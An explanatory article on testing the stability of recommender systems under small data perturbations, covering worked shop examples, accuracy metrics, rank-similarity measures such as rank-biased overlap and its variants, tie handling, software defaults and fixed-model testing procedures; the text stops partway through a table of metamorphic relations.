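# Robustness testing for recommendation systems: do small input changes produce large output changes?

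## What the test asks of a recommender

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that ranks the items in a catalogue for each user. Online shops use recommenders to choose which products to display, and music and video services use them to choose what to offer next. Recommenders work mostly from records of behaviour. Each time a user clicks, buys, plays or rates an item, the service stores one interaction, and a user's interactions in order of time make up that user's history. A robustness test makes a small, deliberate change to such inputs, called a perturbation, then produces the recommendations again and measures how much they change. A recommender is stable if its recommendations barely change, regardless of their quality.

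### From interactions to a list

Suppose a shop has seven products and four customers. Ana has bought a kettle, a teapot and a tray. Ben has bought the same three things and a toaster. Cleo has bought a kettle, a teapot and some mugs, and Dev a tray and a lamp. Nobody has bought the rug. A simple recommender could score each product Ana does not own by counting the purchases that each of its buyers has in common with her. Ben shares three, so the toaster scores 3. Cleo shares two, so the mugs score 2. The lamp scores 1 and the rug 0. If the page has room for two products, Ana sees the toaster and then the mugs. This is her top-2 list. In general, the top-k list is the first k items of the ranking.

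Real recommenders learn the scoring rule from data, but the outline is the same. Que, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation*, write the rule as a function $s(u,i)$, the estimated preference of user $u$ for item $i$. The model computes it for every item the user has not yet interacted with, sorts the items from highest to lowest, and keeps the first $K$:

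$$\pi_K(u) = \text{Top-K}_{\,i \in I \setminus I_u^+}\; s(u,i)$$

Here $I$ is the catalogue and $I_u^+$ is the set of items in the user's history. In some recommenders, the score is a predicted star rating. Sequential recommenders, the kind tested in most of the recent stability research, instead process the history in order and score each item by how likely it is to come next.

Deleting one record, Ben's purchase of the toaster, lowers the toaster's score from 3 to 0 and changes Ana's list to mugs, lamp, even though Ana did nothing. This is no sign of fragility, because the shop has only twelve interactions and one record in twelve is a lot of evidence. It would be worrying if deleting one interaction from a service with a million still rearranged the lists.

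Small input changes can produce large output changes partly because of how sorting treats near-ties. When two items have almost equal scores, a tiny shift in either score can swap their places, and if they are at positions k and k+1, the swap removes one of them from the top-k list. The 2025 paper *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* proposes methods for such near-ties that can return a set of items when the scores leave the choice ambiguous.

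### What to change, and how much counts as small

Researchers most often perturb the training interactions, from which the model learned its scoring rule. A tester can also edit the user's own history when the recommender makes the list, without changing the model. Editing item descriptions makes sense only if the recommender uses them, as many do. *Eval4DiRec* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes multimodal recommenders, which combine images, text and sound, while simpler systems use attributes such as a film's genre. Of the four algorithms that Shriver, Elbaum and colleagues tested on film ratings in *Evaluating Recommender System Stability with Influence-Guided Fuzzing*, only one used genres.

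The three basic edits to interactions are deleting one, inserting one, and replacing the item in one with a different item. All three have everyday counterparts. A missing interaction may be a film that the user watched in a cinema or on a rival service. An extra one may be an accidental click, or a gift that reflects someone else's taste. *Robust Recommender System*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), gives the gift example. A click on the product next to the one the user wanted amounts to a replacement. Where the data are star ratings, a tester can also keep the item and alter the number of stars. Shriver and colleagues call this a "change".

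Insertion and replacement also require choosing which item to put in. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2022) reports tests with a random item, the most popular item and the least popular one. Results from different choices are not interchangeable, so a test report should state how the item was chosen.

Researchers have meant quite different things by a small change. In their 2022 experiments, Oh and colleagues perturb a single interaction in datasets of about 134,000 to 1.3 million interactions. Shriver and colleagues modify 1, 10 or 100 of 100,000 ratings (0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1%). Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2024) also give 0.1% as an example of a minor perturbation in their paper on *FINEST*, a method for making recommenders more stable.

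Betello, Siciliano and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations*, go much further and remove between one and ten interactions from every user. One of their datasets has 6,040 users and a million film ratings, so the largest removal takes out about 6% of the ratings. Losing that much data may be realistic for users who split their viewing between services, but it is a much larger change than one stray click. A recommender whose output changes a lot under this test may still pass one that changes a single click.

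### Why accuracy metrics can miss instability

Developers usually judge a recommender by its accuracy. They hold back an item that the user really chose next, ask the recommender for a list, and look up where the item stands in it. Three metrics are common:

- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all test cases, of one divided by the chosen item's rank, so first place earns 1, second place 1/2 and third place 1/3.
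- Recall@k is the share of a user's held-back items that appear in the top-k list; with a single held-back item, as *Action-On-Item Preference Flow* (2026) points out, it only records whether the item is there.
- Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives each held-back item in the list a credit that shrinks with the logarithm of its rank, and divides the total by the best total possible.

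With one held-back item at rank $r$ inside the list, NDCG comes down to $1/\log_2(r+1)$.

Now suppose the shop has a larger catalogue and Ana's actual next purchase is a teaspoon. Here are two invented top-5 lists for her, one from before a perturbation and one from after.

| Rank | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | toaster | doormat |
| 2 | mugs | clock |
| 3 | teaspoon | teaspoon |
| 4 | lamp | vase |
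| 5 | blender | cushion |

The teaspoon ranks third both times, so its reciprocal rank stays at 1/3, Recall@5 at 1, and NDCG@5 at 0.5. Every other product on Ana's screen has changed, but a developer who watched only the accuracy metrics would see no difference.

The same thing happens with real data. When Oh and colleagues deleted one random interaction and retrained, the MRR of one of their models went from 0.8250 to 0.8241, but its recommendation lists changed considerably. They trace this partly to the training objective, which rewards the model for ranking the true next item as high as possible but doesn't constrain the order of the other items. Accuracy metrics also don't measure whether those other items are good recommendations. Que and colleagues stress that a user's records cover only part of what the user would like, because people can only respond to items they have come across.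 Accuracy metrics count the doormat as a miss, even though it may have been a good suggestion.

Stability without accuracy is possible too. Adomavicius and Zhang, in *Iterative Smoothing Technique for Improving Stability of Recommender Systems*, give the example of a rule that predicts, for any item a user has not rated, the average of that user's existing ratings. If Ana has given a 4 and a 2, the rule predicts 3 for everything. Add a new rating of 3, as predicted, and the average is still 3. By their definition the rule is perfectly stable, but in most real settings more sophisticated algorithms predict better. (It is also useless for ranking, since every unseen item gets the same score.)

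### Where the idea came from, and what it leaves out

The distinction between accuracy and stability goes back to 2004, when O'Mahony and colleagues divided the robustness of a recommender into these two aspects. As Shriver and colleagues summarize it, accuracy here means how good the recommendations are after a change to the data, and stability means how much they differ from those made before it.

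Adomavicius and Zhang made stability a separate measure in 2010 and defined it more narrowly. Suppose the system predicts that a user will give one film 4 stars and another 3, and the user then gives the first film 4. The new rating only confirms what the system predicted, so its prediction for the second film should not change. Any change suggests that the two original predictions were inconsistent. To measure this, they feed a sample of the system's predictions back to it as if users had submitted them, retrain it, and compute how far the remaining predictions shift. *Classification, Ranking, and Top-K Stability of Recommendation Algorithms* later extended the idea from predicted ratings to rankings and top-k lists. Shriver and colleagues dropped the condition that new data must agree with old predictions, and the tests that delete, insert or replace interactions don't require it either.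 Their results are harder to interpret because some of the movement may be a reasonable response to new information.

The vocabulary is not settled. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (2025) uses "stability" for how well a recommender keeps its accuracy on older data after retraining with newer data. Two of its three algorithms score above 1, meaning that their accuracy went up. Such a score is compatible with a complete turnover of the lists. The survey by Zhang and colleagues likewise describes robustness as the ability to give stable recommendations from damaged data, but its formal definition is about performance:

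$$|f_{D}(T) - f_{D+\Delta}(T)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \Delta \text{ with } \|\Delta\| \le \delta$$

In words, if a recommender is trained once on data $D$ and once on $D$ with a perturbation $\Delta$ no larger than $\delta$, its performance on test data $T$ may differ by at most $\varepsilon$. This form is useful because the tester has to state both the size of the change and the tolerance. But if $f$ is MRR or NDCG, the recommender behind Ana's two lists passes with $\varepsilon = 0$. A stability test has to compare the lists themselves instead of their performance.

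Much of the older robustness research studied attacks, which measure something different from general stability. In a shilling attack, someone adds fake users whose ratings push one chosen item up or down in everyone's recommendations, and the experimenter tracks that item. These perturbations are also large. Shriver and colleagues cite an experiment that added 25 to 100 fake users with 3,404 ratings each to a dataset of almost a million ratings, an increase of between 8% and 34%. A general stability test has no target item. It involves making a few edits, usually among existing users and items, and measuring how everyone's list changes. A recommender could resist every attempt to promote one item and still reorder the rest of its lists after one deleted click. For this reason, Oh and colleagues argue in *FINEST* that defences which hold one item's rank steady do not make a recommender stable.

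### Two kinds of test

A fixed-model test keeps the trained model unchanged and edits only the input the recommender uses to make a list. It checks whether one user, at a given moment, would have seen much the same list if one click had been missing or a product description had been worded differently.

The test can be very clean for some systems, such as re-rankers, which take a short list of candidates from another model and put them in their final order. *Towards Principled Learning for Re-ranking in Recommender Systems* (2025) states the principle that swapping two neighbouring candidates in the input should not change the output. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) reports a similar test on film and television data, using the same candidates in three different orders. With 20 candidates, reordering them changed whether a relevant item made the top ten in 27% of comparisons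 for one method and 35% for another. These figures do not count other changes to the list.

In a retraining test, the tester edits the training data, trains a second recommender on the result, and gives both recommenders the same test inputs. This checks whether users across the service would see much the same lists if its records had been slightly different. Only this test can show the effect that Ben's toaster had on Ana. In a typical fixed-model test, the edit affects one user's list, whereas a change to the training data alters the model that serves everyone.

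Not every recommender allows both tests. Zhang and colleagues note that some, including many built on collaborative filtering (which infers a user's taste from the behaviour of similar users), cannot handle a new user or item until someone updates the model. A recommender of this type may store a fixed summary of each user during training and use only that summary afterwards. The tester then has no history to edit at the moment of recommendation, and can find out what an edit would do only by retraining the model. Sequential recommenders take the history as an input, so they allow both tests.

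Retraining makes testing slower. Shriver and colleagues needed over two minutes to train a recommender on just 100,000 ratings, and the training runs of Betello and colleagues took an hour and a half on average, so a tester can try far fewer perturbations than with a fixed model. Retraining also introduces randomness, because training usually starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. Betello and colleagues got considerably different lists from two seeds on identical data. If the seed varies along with the data, a tester cannot tell which of the two changed the lists.

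## Measuring how far two recommendation lists differ

Both kinds of test produce two top-k lists for each user, one before the perturbation and one after. The tester then turns each pair into a number. There are many ways to do this, and the same pair of short lists can score 0.33 or 0.81 on what is nominally the same measure.

One invented example will serve for all of them. A user's top-5 list changes like this:

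- Before: A B C D E
- After: A C B F D

A stays first, B and C swap places, D moves from fourth to fifth, F enters in fourth place, and E drops out. In the formulas below, $X$ is the list before the perturbation, $Y$ is the list after it, and $X_{1:d}$ is the first $d$ items of $X$.

### Counting the items that stay

The simplest measure, overlap@k, is the share of the list that survives:

$$\text{overlap@}k = \frac{|X_{1:k} \cap Y_{1:k}|}{k}$$

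Four of the five items survive here, so overlap@5 is 0.80. Jaccard similarity divides the same four items by all the distinct items in either list:

$$J = \frac{|X_{1:k} \cap Y_{1:k}|}{|X_{1:k} \cup Y_{1:k}|}$$

There are six distinct items, so $J = 4/6 = 0.67$. Both measures run from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same items). When the lists have equal length, each measure determines the other, since $J = o/(2-o)$ for an overlap of $o$. Reporting both for a single user is therefore redundant, but it is important to say which one is reported. For example, if a ten-item list keeps five of its items, the overlap is 0.50 but the Jaccard similarity is 0.33.

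Neither measure depends on order. If the recommender turned A B C D E into E D C B A, both would still be 1. An item that slips from place 5 to place 6 also lowers both scores as much as one that falls to the bottom of the catalogue, so near-ties at the end of the list can lower the scores.

TopOut is cruder still. It is 1 if the old first item has left the list and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{TopOut} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_1 \notin Y_{1:k} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

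A is still in the list, so TopOut is 0. Unlike the other measures, TopOut is worse when it is higher. It is easy to explain to a manager, since its average over users is the share of users who lost their top recommendation. But it would also be 0 if A had dropped to fifth place and four new items had appeared above it.

### Counting pairs in the wrong order

Kendall's tau is a classic statistic for comparing two orderings of the same $n$ items. Take every pair of items and check whether both lists put them in the same order. With $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ in opposite orders,

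$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

This gives 1 for identical orderings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The example lists share A, B, C and D, which form six pairs. Only B and C change order, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 = 0.67$. (That this equals the Jaccard similarity is a coincidence.)

To get that number, though, I had to throw away E and F.

 

Betello and colleagues object to Kendall's tau because it requires both lists to contain exactly the same items, and top-k lists often don't. Workarounds can give badly misleading results. A tutorial in Towards Data Science, for example, compares two people's episode rankings, which have only two episodes in common. Replacing every unshared episode with a placeholder gives a tau of 1.0, which would mean perfect agreement.

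Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar dealt with missing items more carefully in *Comparing Top k Lists* (2003). Their idea is that absence is informative. If a list contains D but not F, then D must rank above F in the full ranking behind it. One can then go through all pairs of items that appear in either list and count the contradictions. The example has three:

- B is above C before the change and below it after.
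- D is above F before, because F is not in the list, and below it after.
- E is above F before and below it after, because each list contains only one of them.

That makes a distance of 3. Two five-item lists with nothing in common would have a distance of 25, so the distance is 0.12 of the maximum, or a similarity of 0.88. If two items are both in one list and both missing from the other, the second list doesn't show how it would order them, so the tester has to choose a penalty for such pairs, usually 0 or 1/2. The example has no such pair, but a penalty of 1/2 would still raise the maximum from 25 to 35.

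The same paper extends Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each item has moved, by counting every missing item as being at rank k+1. The total here is 6 out of a possible 30.

These counts depend on order, but they give no extra weight to the top of the list. Swapping the first two items changes the count as much as swapping the last two, although users are much more likely to notice the first swap.

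### Rank-biased overlap

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced rank-biased overlap (RBO) to compare rankings that share only some of their items, with more weight on the high ranks. It has since become the main measure in research on recommender stability. The calculation takes the overlap at depth 1, then at depth 2, and so on, and forms a weighted average:

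$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d, \qquad A_d = \frac{|X_{1:d} \cap Y_{1:d}|}{d}$$

$A_d$ is the agreement at depth $d$. The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. It can be interpreted as the probability that a reader comparing the two lists from the top down continues after each rank. This reader compares $1/(1-p)$ ranks on average, so values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 correspond to comparing 5, 10 and 20 results (Corsi and Urbano, 2024, *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*).

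With $p = 0.9$, the example works out as follows.

| Depth | Shared items | Agreement | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.00 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| 2 | A | 0.50 | 0.0900 | 0.0450 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 1.00 | 0.0810 | 0.0810 |
| 4 | A, B, C | 0.75 | 0.0729 | 0.0547 |
| 5 | A, B, C, D | 0.80 | 0.0656 | 0.0525 |

The products add up to only 0.33, even though the two lists share four of their five items and the same first choice, because the sum stops at depth 5.

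### The problem with short lists

Suppose the perturbation had changed nothing. The agreement would be 1 at every depth, and the sum would be just the total of the weights:

$$0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + 0.0729 + 0.0656 = 1 - 0.9^5 = 0.41$$

With $p = 0.9$, two identical five-item lists have a rank-biased overlap of only 0.41, because the other 0.59 of the weight belongs to depths beyond the end of the list. The maximum score for lists of $k$ items is $1 - p^k$, which for $p = 0.9$ is 0.65 at ten items, 0.88 at twenty and 0.995 at fifty. A score of 0.6 could therefore mean almost perfect stability on a ten-item list and considerable change on a fifty-item one.

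Betello and colleagues correct this with finite rank-biased overlap (FRBO). They subtract the lowest value that the truncated sum can take and divide by the distance between its lowest and highest values. If the list is no longer than half the catalogue, two lists can be completely different, so the lowest value is 0 and the formula reduces to

$$\text{FRBO@}k = \frac{1-p}{1-p^k}\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

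For the example, that is 0.333/0.410 = 0.81. *On Rank-Biased Overlap with Finite and Conjoint Domains* (Kriebel, 2024) reaches the same normalization another way, by rescaling the weights to add up to 1 over a finite catalogue. *FINEST* (Oh et al.) defines RBO as a sum over the whole catalogue. With thousands of items, the missing weight is negligible, so the correction makes no practical difference.

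The original RBO already had ways of handling the unseen part of a ranking. One is to report bounds. The four shared items remain shared at depths 6, 7 and beyond, so even if the lists never agree on another item, the full RBO cannot be below 0.54. If they agree as much as possible from there on, it reaches 0.92. The truncated figure of 0.33 is thus lower than any value the full measure could take. Another option is to extrapolate, on the assumption that the agreement at the last visible depth continues forever:

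$$\text{RBO}_{\text{EXT}} = A_k\,p^k + (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

This also gives 0.81 for the example, but its values aren't always close to FRBO's. The next table compares A B C D E with three other lists, again with $p = 0.9$.

| Version of the measure | A C B F D | A B C D E | E D C B A |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBO cut off at depth 5 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Lower bound on full RBO | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
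| FRBO@5 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Extrapolated RBO | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Plain average of the agreements | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

For the reversed list, extrapolated RBO is twice FRBO. Both lists contain the same five items by depth 5, so the extrapolation assumes perfect agreement at every greater depth, and those depths get 59% of the weight. Extrapolating makes sense when a tester has seen only five of a search engine's thousand results. It seems like the wrong choice when the page shows only five products, because most of the score then depends on items that no user sees.

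Betello and colleagues criticize average overlap, the plain average in the last row, because more agreement further down does not always raise the score. FRBO has the same drawback. In the example, D becomes a shared item at depth 5, yet the plain average falls from 0.8125 at depth 4 to 0.81 at depth 5, and FRBO falls from 0.816 to 0.814. Both are averages, so they drop whenever the agreement at the next depth is below the average so far. The truncated sum never falls as depth increases, but dividing it by its maximum removes that property. FRBO@10 and FRBO@20 are therefore different measurements, and a tester should fix k before looking at the results.

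### What unrelated lists score

A similarity of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated lists would score. For RBO this is easy to derive. Take two random orderings of the same $N$ items. Any item among the first $d$ of one ordering has a probability of $d/N$ of being among the first $d$ of the other. The expected number of shared items is therefore $d \times d/N$, and dividing by $d$ gives an expected agreement of $d/N$. Putting this into the formula for RBO gives, for a large catalogue,

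$$E[\text{RBO}] \approx \frac{1-p}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} d\,p^{\,d-1} = \frac{1}{N(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.9$ that is $10/N$, or 0.01 for a catalogue of 1,000 items. A plain average over all depths is completely different:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N}\frac{d}{N} = \frac{N+1}{2N} \approx 0.5$$

This is about 0.5 however large the catalogue is.

Simulations in *Average Rank-Biased Overlap between independent rankings* (Dragnev, 2024), which aimed to provide the reference values that RBO lacked, agree with the derivation. With 1,000 items and lists long enough for the score to settle, the average score was 0.005 for $p = 0.8$, 0.010 for $p = 0.9$ and 0.020 for $p = 0.95$, matching the predictions to three decimal places. For $p = 0.99$, the average was 0.097 at a length of 350 and still rising toward the predicted 0.1. Shorter lists score lower, for example 0.004 for lists of five items with $p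 = 0.9$.

The other measures also have chance levels. For two random top-10 lists drawn from 1,000 items, the expected overlap is 0.01, Jaccard similarity is about 0.005, and TopOut is 0.99.

A score above chance doesn't show that a recommender is stable. Recommenders tend to favour popular items, so even two that have learned very different things about a user may recommend some of the same products. A score of 0.3 against a chance level of 0.01 therefore shows only that the lists are related. Comparing lists from models trained with different seeds gives a more demanding reference point.

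### An inconsistency in published RBO figures

In their 2022 paper, Oh and colleagues recommend $p = 0.9$ but give 0.5 as the score for random lists. These are inconsistent, because with $p = 0.9$ random lists would score around 0.01 in a catalogue of 1,000 items and 0.001 in one of 10,000. A plain average gives 0.5, so either the 0.5 is a mistake in the text or the experiments used a plain average.

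The documentation of their released code lists nine settings, from the number of training epochs to the learning rate, but it doesn't include $p$ or say how the program computes RBO. A software default is one possible explanation. PyPI's *Rank-biased Overlap (RBO)*, the page for a Python package that computes the measure, shows a call that compares the list 1, 2, 3 with 1, 3, 2 without specifying $p$. The result is 0.8333, the plain average of the agreements 1, 1/2 and 1, whereas $p = 0.9$ would give 0.23 for the truncated sum or 0.96 with extrapolation. Anyone who used this package without setting $p$ would get a chance level of 0.5, but whether this happened here is a guess.

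RBO and the plain average can give very different scores for the same change. Suppose a perturbation to the input of a system that ranks 1,000 items swaps the top ten with the next ten, keeping the order within each group and leaving all other ranks unchanged. A user who sees ten items now sees ten different ones. RBO with $p = 0.9$ is 0.25, but the plain average is 0.99, because the lists agree perfectly at the 981 depths from 20 onward. The first ten ranks carry 86% of the weight in RBO with $p = 0.9$, but only about 6% in the plain average.

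A published RBO of 0.6 can therefore mean two very different things. If it is a plain average, the lists are only slightly more similar than random ones. If it was calculated with $p = 0.9$, they are far more similar than random ones, and most of that similarity is near the top. Comparisons between models within one paper are still valid if the paper used one formula throughout, although a plain average would rank the models mostly by how stable they are in parts of the catalogue that nobody sees. Comparisons between papers are unsafe. In particular, the RBO figures of Oh and colleagues should not be compared with the FRBO figures of Betello and colleagues, who cut their lists off at 20 items.

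Anyone who can run the code behind a figure can quickly check which weighting it uses by shuffling the catalogue twice and scoring the two orderings against each other. A score near 0.5 indicates a plain average, and a score near $10/N$ indicates $p = 0.9$.

### Ties

All the formulas so far assume that each item has its own rank. A recommender that counts shared purchases, like the one in the shop with seven products, will often give several items the same score. If B and C had tied after the perturbation, the recommender might have printed either A C B F D, with an FRBO of 0.81, or A B C F D, with an FRBO of 0.92.

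Corsi and Urbano work out three ways of handling this, which differ in what a tie means:

- If tied items really are equal, they all occupy the highest rank of their group. The agreement at depth 2 in the example is then 0.80.
- If a tie means that the order is unknown, one can average over every possible order. This gives an agreement of 0.75 at depth 2 and an FRBO of 0.87, halfway between the two printed lists.
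- One can also correct that average for the information lost through ties, which gives 0.87 at depth 2. This version guarantees that a ranking with ties scores 1 when compared with itself.

They tested the effect of the choice on pairs of web search rankings that contained ties. The choice changed the score by more than 0.01 in about 12% of comparisons, and by more than 0.1 in about 4%. In synthetic rankings, where on average over half the items were tied, the score changed by more than 0.01 in about 70% of comparisons. They advise against breaking ties by document ID, because tied items then appear in the same order in both rankings, which inflates the similarity. They also advise against breaking ties at random, because that adds noise. *A Probabilistic Account of the Uncertainty Due to Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Chládek, 2025) examines the related problem of how uncertain a score is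 when the rankings contain ties.

The advice about IDs has an exception for stability tests. If the live service breaks ties by item ID, users see the tied items in that order, so the displayed lists are the right ones to compare. If the service breaks ties at random, users will see changes even without a perturbation, and averaging over the possible orders of the tied items keeps this noise out of the result.

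### Software

Programs that compute RBO can return different values for the same pair of lists. PyTerrier, a Python toolkit for search experiments, uses a default of $p = 0.99$, which makes the chance level ten times as high as with 0.9. The *rbo* function in the R package gespeR returns the extrapolated version, but by default it compares the lists only down to half the length of the longer one. For the example, it would use the top two ranks and return 0.55 instead of 0.81. Its help page also describes a high $p$ as emphasizing the top of the list, which is the reverse of the standard definition. A Python implementation on GitHub changes the definition of overlap to allow for ties, which according to Corsi and Urbano makes its results wrong for rankings without ties.

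The most careful option is probably rbstar, a Python toolkit that Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues released in *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (2025). It averages over the possible orders of tied items and returns a score, which is the lower bound on full RBO, along with an upper bound. Two identical five-item lists get a score of 0.67 and an upper bound of 1, so reporting only the score would understate stability on short lists.

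The toolkit also includes rank-biased alignment, a newer measure that weights each shared item by the average of its two ranks:

$$\text{RBA} = \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{e \in X \cap Y} p^{\,(\text{rank}_X(e) + \text{rank}_Y(e))/2}$$

In the example, the score is 0.34, compared with a maximum of 0.41 for identical lists, a ratio of 0.83. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from losing E, and very little comes from swapping B and C. This measure may suit testers who care about items disappearing but don't mind adjacent items swapping places.

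Before relying on any package, it is worth testing it on two identical lists, two lists with nothing in common, and the worked example, then comparing the results with the table above, which lists the values each version produces.

### Equally good replacements

Every measure in this section compares items only by identity. If the recommender replaces a red kettle with the same kettle in blue, these measures count the red kettle as removed. Houben (2025), in *Extending Rank-Biased Overlap (RBO) to Relevance Profiles*, gives the example of two rankings that share no documents but have the same relevance grades (3, 2 and 0). Their ordinary RBO is 0, although they may be equally useful. Houben's alternative replaces the agreement at each depth with a comparison of the relevance each list has accumulated by that depth.

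This method works if someone has graded every item, as is common in search research. Recommender datasets usually contain only what users went on to choose, and then the method has the same problem as the accuracy metrics. Ana's two lists from the previous section, which share only the teaspoon, would score 1. A simpler remedy is to compute overlap twice, once on items and once on categories. If the items change but the categories don't, the recommender is swapping close substitutes.

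### Which measure to use

If the page shows recommendations in a grid, where position matters little, overlap@k with k set to the grid size is the natural choice and is easy to understand. Jaccard similarity gives the same information for each user and is mainly useful for comparison with earlier papers. If users read from the top down, FRBO@k is better, with $p$ chosen so that $1/(1-p)$ is roughly the number of items they look at. Reporting both overlap@k and FRBO@k helps show what kind of change occurred, since high overlap with low FRBO means the items stayed but their order changed.

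TopOut is relevant when one recommendation gets most of the attention, such as a video that plays automatically, but a tester should also count how often the first item changes at all. Kendall's tau is appropriate when both lists must contain the same items, as with a re-ranker that receives a fixed set of candidates. The top-k version by Fagin and colleagues extends it to lists whose items differ. Full RBO suits comparisons of long rankings, for instance when another system will filter the list before users see it. Older tests on star ratings often measure the shift in predicted ratings instead of comparing lists.

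Whatever the measure, a result can be compared with others only if the report gives k, $p$, the version of the formula, the treatment of ties and the size of the catalogue.

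## Changing a user's history or an item's description without retraining

Tests that keep the model fixed are faster than tests that retrain it, but they are less common. Zhang and colleagues leave them out of their survey because some recommenders cannot be tested this way.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the trained model. This includes switching off dropout, a training technique that ignores random parts of a neural network. If it stays on, the lists vary from run to run.
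2. Produce each user's list twice from the unedited history and check that the two lists are identical.
3. Give some users a completely different history and check that their lists change.
4. Choose the users to test and draw a random edit for each, such as deleting one interaction. If the test also measures accuracy, leave the held-back item alone.
5. Produce the lists again from the edited histories.
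6. Compare each user's two lists with overlap@k or FRBO@k, then average over users and over several random edits.

The checks in steps 2 and 3 are quick, and skipping them can make the test meaningless. Michiels, Verachtert and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework and Toolkit for Testing the Correctness of Recommendation Algorithms*, ran similar checks on popular Python packages. All 99 runs passed the repeat check. To see whether a model uses new interactions, they trained it on part of each user's history, then requested one list from that part and one from the full history. Four of 28 runs failed this check. Two of the algorithms that failed, SVD and NMF in the RecPack package, rely on user summaries fixed during training, so they would score perfectly on a stability test for any edit.

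Step 5 can also mislead, because most recommenders leave out items that the user already has. If the tester deletes the kettle from Ana's history, the kettle becomes eligible again and may go to the top of her list, a change that doesn't reflect how sensitive the scores are. The simplest fix is to exclude the deleted or inserted item from both lists.

Many sequential recommenders use only the most recent interactions, so editing an older one has no effect on their output. Inserting an item can make the input longer than any the model was trained on. This happened in *When History Misleads* (2026), where nearly all histories from an industrial dataset already had the maximum length of 30. The paper warns that insertions and deletions are not symmetric, because they differ in history length, the positions of the other items and content. It is better to report their results separately than to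 average them.

*Recommendation Is a Dish Better Served Warm* (2025) tests larger deletions. It leaves the trained model fixed, keeps only N randomly chosen interactions from each test user's history, and sorts them by time. Random selection avoids favouring old or recent interactions, and sorting ensures that a sequential model still receives a plausible history.

### Why lists flip

Suppose an edit moves no item's score by more than $e$. If item $a$ starts more than $2e$ above item $b$, it must stay above it. In the worst case $a$ falls by $e$ and $b$ rises by $e$, which still leaves a gap:

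$$s'(a) \ge s(a) - e > s(b) + e \ge s'(b)$$

By the same argument, the top $k$ items all stay in the list if the scores at ranks $k$ and $k+1$ differ by more than $2e$, although their order may change. If many items have scores close to the one at rank $k$, a much smaller $e$ is enough to change which items are in the list.

How large $e$ can be depends on the recommender. One simple type represents each item as a unit vector, a list of numbers with length 1, so that similar items point in similar directions. The dot product of two such vectors measures their similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. The recommender averages the vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of the $n$ items in the history and scores a candidate $w$ by its similarity to that average:

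$$s(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot v_j$$

Replacing $v_1$ with another item $v'$ changes the score by

$$s'(w) - s(w) = \frac{w \cdot v' - w \cdot v_1}{n}$$

Both dot products lie between −1 and 1, so the score can change by at most $2/n$, and any gap above $4/n$ is safe. This threshold is 0.4 for a history of 10 items and 0.04 for a history of 100. Deleting an item also changes the score by at most $2/n$, and inserting one changes it by at most $2/(n+1)$.

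Suppose a blender is fifth on a user's recommendation list with a score of 0.62 and a lamp is sixth with 0.60. The tester replaces an item in the user's history whose similarity is 0.7 to the blender and 0.4 to the lamp with one whose similarity to both is 0.2. If the history has 10 items, the blender falls by 0.05 to 0.57 and the lamp by 0.02 to 0.58, so the lamp replaces the blender in the top five. If it has 100 items, the scores fall only to 0.615 and 0.598, and the blender stays fifth.

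The gap of 0.02 was below the safe level in both cases, but only the shorter history produced a flip. Meeting the condition guarantees that the order will survive, but failing it does not mean that the order will change. In practice the guarantee rarely applies. Scores in this recommender lie between −1 and 1, so in a catalogue of 10,000 items the average gap between adjacent scores is at most 0.0002. A gap that small is safe only if the user's history has more than 20,000 items. Gaps near the top may be wider, but a tester will usually still have to measure stability.

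The bound is too loose for similar items. An edit that raises one kettle's score tends to raise another's, so the gap between them changes less than either score. In the averaging recommender, the gap between candidates $a$ and $b$ can change by at most $2\lVert a-b \rVert/n$, where $\lVert a-b \rVert$ is the distance between their vectors. For two candidates with a similarity of 0.9 and a user with a history of 10 items, this lowers the safe gap from 0.4 to 0.09.

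Sequential recommenders usually give recent items more weight. If an average gives the last item a weight of 0.3, replacing that item can move a score by 0.6, however long the history is. *S2-CAR* (2026) reports a pattern consistent with this for SASRec, a widely used sequential model. Deleting half the items from the last part of a history consistently reduced accuracy, while deleting half the items from the middle did little or no harm and sometimes helped slightly with longer histories. A test that picks positions at random will mostly edit positions where SASRec is least sensitive, so results for the last few positions are worth reporting separately.

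### When the list should change

Adding a pram and a cot to Ana's history should probably change her recommendations. A fixed-model test therefore needs a way to tell a reasonable change from an excessive one, even though nobody knows what the correct list is.

Software testers have the same problem with any program whose right answer is unknown. One of their solutions is the metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should respond to a given change in the input. Michiels and colleagues use remainders as an example. Adding the divisor to a number must not change the remainder, so 7 and 12 must leave the same remainder when divided by 5. A tester can check this without knowing that the remainder is 2.

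Some relations for the shop would be:

| Edit | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Swap two purchases from the same order | The list stays the same |
| Replace the red kettle with the same kettle in blue | The list hardly changes |
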